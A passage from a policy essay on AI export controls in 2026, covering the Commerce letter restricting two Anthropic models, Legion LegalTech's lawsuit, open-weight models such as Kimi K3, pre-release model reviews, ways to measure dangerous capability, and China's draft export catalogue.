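The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to object code. A skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat showing object code to a foreign colleague as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chat a release. The comparison works only inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. Even so, an exporter who sends object code abroad has sent the program itself, whereas Anthropic had not sent the model to anyone.

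The distillation argument is a policy reason to limit bulk querying by rival laboratories, but it gives little reason to stop a foreign lawyer from drafting a contract with Fable 5. The letter treated both uses alike.

### Answers as controlled technology

The government could avoid the problem of release if it treated each answer as the controlled item, because the user plainly receives the answer. The EAR define technology by its content, so instructions for producing a controlled item would need a license to go to China whether an engineer or a model wrote them.

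Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes this case in detail. Its writers, from the Law Reform Institute, worked with a specialist in the State Department's arms export rules and questioned publicly available models from four leading American developers. Every model produced information that those rules would probably control in at least one category of weapons, in response to plain questions and with no attempt to get around safeguards. The writers acknowledge that they built nothing to check whether the information was correct, and that they wanted to show the problem exists rather than measure it.

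They argue that the exporter in such a case is the company that runs the model, because it decides who gets access and what the filters block. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, so the company would not necessarily be excused because a user tricked it. The exclusion for published information does not always protect the company either. A model often repeats what is already on public websites, which is free to export, but it can also combine scattered facts into something nobody has published and write it for one person.

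On this theory, a developer would have to classify every answer before sending it. Deciding whether a single document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the reader's nationality and location, which users can misstate. The developer could instead refuse whole subjects, but the controls apply to so much of aerospace, chipmaking and advanced manufacturing that the model would be much less useful to honest engineers. Foreign developers without such rules would gain customers. The Just Security article therefore recommends strict expectations for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones elsewhere. It also recommends that officials consider what foreign models can already do.

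The theory is legally sound when applied to a particular answer, such as a working recipe for a controlled chip process. It doesn't support the June letter, which controlled the two models by name and didn't mention their answers. It would also apply equally to older models and other developers, none of which received a letter on June 12.

### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and its programmers included Canadians working in Canada. In its complaint, Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). It asked the court to cancel the order.

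Legion argued that no statute gave Commerce this power. The 2018 Act, like its predecessor, exempts most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a claim that the department had exceeded its authority under the Act was more promising than a claim that it had made a bad decision. The company also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rasser says that doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February decision striking down the administration's emergency-powers tariffs.

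Another claim was that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which the 1977 emergency powers law protects. The Harvard essay treats this protection as a limit on sanctions law but not on the EAR. But Section 1758 has its own exception for whatever the 1977 law protects, so Legion could have raised the point against the half of the letter based on Section 1758, with the same uncertainty as any other use of that exception.

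Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, so no court ruled on the license requirement. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government kept its theory that access is an export without having to defend it in court, and the next company to get such a letter will have no precedent to cite.

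Sanctions law would not have been a safer legal basis for the license requirement. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia, but the protection for informational materials applies directly to sanctions, and the Treasury has no close equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

### The process Congress had designed

| | Identification under Section 1758 | The June letter |
|---|---|---|
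| Decision | Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies | Signed by the Commerce Secretary |
| Notice | Public notice and comment | Private letter, effective at once |
| Criteria | Development abroad, effect on US development, likely effectiveness | None stated |
| Coverage | Everyone who has the technology | Two models from one company |
| Speed | Nine months from the Act to the first listing | About a day after Amazon's warning |
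| End | No fixed date | Negotiated after 18 days |

The speed is defensible because Congress created interim controls for urgent cases, and officials could not wait for public comments if they believed that attackers could soon use a flaw in a widely available product. Naming the two models in the letter also avoided the problem of definition.

Other developers learned nothing from it. On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process before identifying the models as an emerging technology, what evidence it had of a military intelligence risk, and what Anthropic had to do to get the requirement lifted. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability. Section 1758 requires the agencies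 to consider much the same things.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use its temporary class for unlisted items once it knows which technical features concern it. Every developer would then have a published description to compare with its own models. BIS did this for geospatial software in 2020, but it had to specify four features of the program to make the entry workable. For a model like Fable 5, the feature of concern was how easily someone could defeat its safeguards, and the industry had no agreed scale for that. After the episode, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting one that would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The first score is a version of the foreign availability test, but it also counts American models.

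Rasser objects that a private report from Amazon's chief executive to a cabinet secretary set off the shutdown, with no publicly known independent check. Amazon was an unusual informant because it competes with Anthropic and also profits from its success. Rasser proposes a statutory agency that could check such a claim within 72 hours and choose a proportionate remedy, from a required repair up to a temporary restriction, with a written finding within 30 days. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions, so the main dispute was over procedure and evidence.

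### Models sold as free of US controls

The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the letter, under a license that lets anyone download and run it, and promoted it as available across borders. The next day the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defense contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models so they could control their own fate.

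Graylin and Rosenwasser, who report these announcements, regard the three foreign releases as responses to the American order. The order may have prompted the advertising, but it could hardly have prompted the models themselves, which take longer than a day or two to build. A Business Today (2026) headline similarly linked India's support for 12 AI projects to the ban, but the timing alone does not show that the ban caused it.

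Customers were already moving to Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers choose to compare suppliers, so these figures probably overstate the shift in the whole market. Singapore had also based its national model on Qwen. Price explains much of the shift. Rasser notes that American models cost more than capable Chinese ones.

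The ban gave foreign buyers a new reason, apart from price and quality, to switch to models they can download. A company that relied on Fable 5 in June lost access overnight because of a dispute it had no part in, and the letter that restored access allows Commerce to withdraw it again. A downloaded model may be weaker, but no government can shut off a copy the company already has.

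## 2026: Published weights, model reviews and China's draft list

On July 16, 2026, a month after the Anthropic letter, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. Buyers who wanted a model that no government could switch off now had a stronger option. Within a day, Kimi K3 replaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (building the part of a website that users see). According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), no Chinese model had done that before.

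### How far behind the open models are

K3 ranked a little lower on benchmarks that combine many tests. AKE's *China* (2026), a risk consultancy's briefing, reports that independent evaluators put it third among model families on several of these, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier estimate in Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* put the strongest open-weight models about 15 percent behind closed ones. American companies have released newer models since July, so the gap has probably widened again.

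The evidence conflicts on hacking, which worried the Commerce Department in June. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released the day after the letter, as almost as good as Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cites a US–UK government analysis that put the top Chinese models significantly behind the American ones in offensive cyber ability. Both could be true, because an attacker has to do more than find a flaw, but the government analysis deserves more weight on offensive ability overall.

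The leading open models are mostly Chinese. Developers who want a model they can modify and run themselves increasingly start with Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). The think tank adds that testers have found these models much easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards than American ones. The Chinese models still win customers, largely on price, because anyone with servers can offer them and competition among hosts pushes the price down toward the cost of computing.

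### Why no license is needed to download them

If an engineer in Lyon downloads K3 from a server in Virginia, a file leaves the United States, which would ordinarily be an export. But the exclusion for published material exempts K3 from license requirements, whether its weights count as technology or as software.

The exclusion also applies to American models. On the usual reading, a developer that needed a license to send its weights to one company in India could post them publicly without one, even though nobody can undo the publication. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, count this gap in American law among the reasons Beijing supports open weights. They also mention a shortage of computing power that, by the estimate of leading Chinese AI founders, leaves China about two years behind.

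K3's release reopened a debate in Washington over whether to restrict open models. Lawfare reported in September that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table", and that critics of Chinese models wanted to make companies liable for hosting the models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations warned against broad restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) bases their case on the example of open-source software, which supports most of the internet and runs in US military systems.

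Sanctions would stop American companies from paying Moonshot, but someone who downloads K3 pays Moonshot nothing. The 1977 emergency powers law also protects "informational materials", and a court might decide that published weights qualify. Making hosts liable would have more effect, because a company that sells access to K3 can be found and has business to lose. Host liability would not affect a user abroad or an American who runs a private copy.

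In its statement on open-weight models, Anthropic says it is concerned that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI for military superiority or repression, and that this concern applies whether or not the weights are open. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army. Anthropic competes with the open models, but its argument is sound for state military use. It does not cover criminals and small groups, who can't train a model and depend on what others publish.

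### What export controls can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. The record of the last four years suggests three candidates: training chips, unpublished weights, and the computers that run the finished model.

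Controls on training chips still make the next Chinese model slower and more expensive to build, but they do much less to restrict the use of a model that already exists. At one byte per weight, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them can hold one copy. The November 2026 rule on renting chips requires a license for about 758 H100s or more, so a Chinese customer could rent enough to hold 21 copies of K3 without a license. That would be too few chips to train a rival to K3, but plenty for a small group of hackers to run it.

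A government can act most effectively just before publication, while one company still holds the weights. Beijing can do this with Moonshot, but Washington can do it only with American developers, whose open models are not the leading ones. *Model Panic*, from R Street, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere. For a capability that K3 already has, it is hard to see how restricting one provider could do more than the latter.

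### Licensing a publication

Requiring a license to publish weights would also raise the constitutional question that the encryption cases of the 1990s left unsettled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections.

American courts have long required such protections when officials must approve speech in advance. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time. If they refuse, a court must be able to review the refusal promptly, and the government must go to court to justify it. The federal appeals panel that ruled for Daniel Bernstein in 1999 found that the encryption licensing system did not meet these requirements. If weights or access to a model counted as speech, the June letter to Anthropic would have failed them too,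 because it had no end date, gave no criteria and left little room for judicial review.

The government would have a better case for controlling weights than it had for source code. Programmers read source code and learn from it, while nobody reads 2.8 trillion numbers. Researchers do study weights with software, however, and a court could treat that as reading. Vagle's proposal avoids the dispute by making the system lawful either way. The government would give up little, mainly the freedom to delay a decision indefinitely.

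The Manhattan Institute would rather encourage American developers to publish. AI companies have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbor, a legal protection that would let competitors cooperate against security threats, including copying of their models through distillation. The institute proposes that companies claiming this protection commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. American open releases are now occasional and voluntary, and a schedule would give buyers an alternative to Qwen and DeepSeek that they could plan around.

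The companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, and publishing a model gives a rival more than it could extract through distillation. Companies with the most to lose might reject the bargain and do without the safe harbor. The proposal also depends on someone deciding which models are safe to publish, and the federal government was already trying to answer a similar question.

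### A review with unpublished criteria

President Trump's June executive order on advanced AI (EO 14409) provided for federal reviews of new models before release, which the government has reportedly been conducting since August. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and criticizes the government for not publishing the framework governing it. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether participating companies could share their models with foreign governments.

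The review is formally voluntary, but the June letter gave companies reason to treat it as mandatory. Anthropic got its two models back partly by promising the government earlier access to new ones, and other developers would probably be reluctant to risk the consequences of declining.

Keeping the criteria private could make them harder to evade. Nvidia designed three chips to fall just outside published limits, and a developer could similarly tune a model to a published test. A precise description of dangerous knowledge might also help people seeking that knowledge. But a developer that doesn't know the criteria can't tell in advance whether its model needs a review, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies alike. Supercomputer makers had the same complaint about the unpublished rules of the 1980s.

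Open-weight models are reportedly exempt from review before release. Review would matter most for them, because a company can fix a hosted model after a mistake but cannot recall published weights. The exemption makes more sense as trade policy. Moonshot and Alibaba are unlikely to submit their models to Washington, so reviews would delay only American open-weight developers, and the administration wants those developers to catch up.

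### Three ways to define a dangerous capability

Whoever writes the criteria, whether public or secret, has to define what a model must be able to do to meet them. The 2025 rule used a training compute threshold. The main alternatives are test scores, measurements of how much a model helps people, and demonstrated misuse.

**Test scores** are easy to obtain and compare, but they depend on the choice of test. K3 ranked first on one leaderboard and third on others in the same month. Scores also rise when a company gives the model better tools or, as with o1, many attempts. Questions that have leaked into the training data inflate scores too.

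**Uplift studies** measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it, which is closer to what officials care about. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Opus 4 in which participants wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had the model averaged 63 percent, each with a margin of 13 points. The model therefore multiplied scores by about 2.5, but the margins allow for a factor as low as 1.3 (50 against 38) or above 6 (76 against 12). A license threshold of three times, for example, would fall inside that range. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's own danger threshold, and released it with stricter safeguards.

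Larger groups would narrow the margins of error but cost more, and they would not stop the baseline from changing. An uplift study compares the model with whatever people can already get. Anyone with an internet connection in 2026 can download K3, so the comparison group does better than it would have done a year earlier, and the measured uplift of every new model shrinks. The study therefore works like a foreign availability test that updates automatically, and a model can drop below the threshold without changing.

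**Demonstrated misuse** is the most concrete evidence. According to R Street, when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the model had already found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in other widely used software. These findings showed that the ability was real without the need for a benchmark. But a demonstration shows only what somebody happened to look for. In June, for example, the government blocked Fable 5 over a result that other models could reproduce. This measure is also the last to become available, because a model must exist, and often be on sale, before anyone can misuse it.

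Compute could serve as the first filter, tests and uplift studies could provide evidence, and officials could then make a judgment. This suits a review in which experts look at each model, but it does not produce a control-list entry that an exporter can apply alone, as the maker of a milling machine can.

### China's draft, entry by entry

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. Twenty-three concern AI, according to the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026), and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 of the technologies and require a license to export the other 26.

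*Beijing's Turn* (Token Runner, 2026) translates parts of the annex. It and *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong 荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, give many of the technical limits. The table compares these limits with the closest samples in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2018 notice.

| Subject | US notice, 2018 | China's draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Neural networks and deep learning | Restricted if developers used at least 10^26 operations in training, or if the model has at least 2 trillion weights or ranks in the world's top ten |
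| Agents, which plan and carry out tasks themselves | Planning, such as scheduling and game playing | Restricted if they can split a task into 20 or more steps, work in groups of 60 or more, or use 200 or more tools, at stated success rates |
| Chips | AI chipsets | Restricted: design of AI chips at 14 nanometres or below; advanced packaging |
| Computing | AI cloud technologies | Restricted: technology for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards |
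| Voices | Voiceprint technologies | Restricted: voiceprint recognition |
| Hacking | None | Prohibited: AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Restricted: AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities |
| Training data | None | Prohibited: models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service. Restricted: the same for "important data" |

The comparison is a little unfair to the Bureau, which was asking what to control, while China's ministries had already consulted companies privately. The ministries also had eight more years of experience, including the American rule of 2025, which used the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Still, a developer can check its training compute and count its weights without asking anyone. The category "neural networks and deep learning" gave developers nothing similar to measure.

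Other limits are harder to apply. Token Runner reports that the top ten means the ranking on "mainstream public evaluations" at the time of export. A model can therefore need a license in March but not in June because rivals have overtaken it, which keeps the control from falling behind the technology. But companies and officials could disagree over which evaluations are mainstream, and a developer could pick one that ranks its model outside the top ten.

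To meet the limit for agents, an agent must break a task into at least 20 subtasks with 80 percent accuracy and succeed at 90 percent of the subtasks. If the subtasks succeed or fail independently, an agent with a 90 percent success rate completes all 20 only about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). The result also depends on the tasks tested. An agent that passes on booking flights may fail on repairing software, so unless the final version names a standard test, two companies could honestly reach different answers about the same agent.

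The criterion based on data has a different weakness. "Core data" and "important data" are legal categories for information that affects national security or the economy. The developer knows whether such data went into a model, but a customs officer or a foreign buyer cannot tell from the finished weights.

A ministry spokesperson told CCTV News (央视新闻, 2026), in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, that most of the technologies had specific technical indicators, so some entries may have no numbers at all. This matters for vulnerability discovery, because security companies everywhere use AI to find and fix flaws, and attackers use the same tools.

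### Open releases and foreign users

The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. By Rong's reading, K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion weights, but their open versions are exempt. So is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights and would otherwise be covered only because it ranks in the top ten. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model above the limit, would be covered. The ministries named no models, so these are one magazine's classifications.

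Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, say that a company newly publishing a restricted technology as open source would still need a license but would get it automatically. The same would apply to a company running its own data center abroad, doing joint research overseas or working on international standards. Officials would learn of a release without having to approve it on its merits, as under the American encryption rules of 2000.

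The draft also defines for China what counts as exporting a model, a question the June letter left in dispute in the United States. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Putting a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers counts as an export. Letting foreigners use it through an app, a website or a programming interface does not, nor does providing a "lightweight" version that runs on a user's device. The ministry did not say how small a model must be to count as lightweight.

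China has commercial reasons to set the boundary there. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba and others could continue to expand abroad while Beijing gained more oversight of transfers. Foreign customers would keep paying for Chinese models, but the know-how would stay in China. An American rule with the same boundary would have left almost all of Fable 5's users unaffected in June, but it would have done nothing about the hacking risk that worried officials.

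The case of Manus, an AI agent company, suggests that Beijing most wants to prevent foreign takeovers of companies that developed AI in China. Rong describes how Manus developed its product in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025, and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026 using foreign investment rules, as the US government does through CFIUS, and Manus abandoned the sale in August. The October announcement adds a second check by requiring companies to register before a listed technology's owner comes under foreign control, as well as before they sell or license the technology abroad.

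Registration began on the day of the announcement, before the public had commented. It resembles the interim controls the US Congress allowed in 2018, but it applies to every exporter of the listed technologies and requires them only to report. By October 23 the Chinese developer MiniMax had told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and foreign licensing of some of its models.

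Analysts disagree about whether open releases will continue. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a potential shift away from China's long support for open releases. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is letting releases continue while showing that it can stop them. Cheung and Wang had predicted in August that China would release basic models freely, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones within China.

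The draft supports Thorbecke's reading. In July officials had discussed much harsher options with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, up to a ban on publishing their most advanced models, as CNAS (2026) noted that month. The October draft offers automatic licenses instead. But officials can stop granting licenses automatically without rewriting the list, and a developer now has to tell the government before it publishes weights. A change of policy would affect only future models, since nobody can withdraw the copies users have already downloaded.
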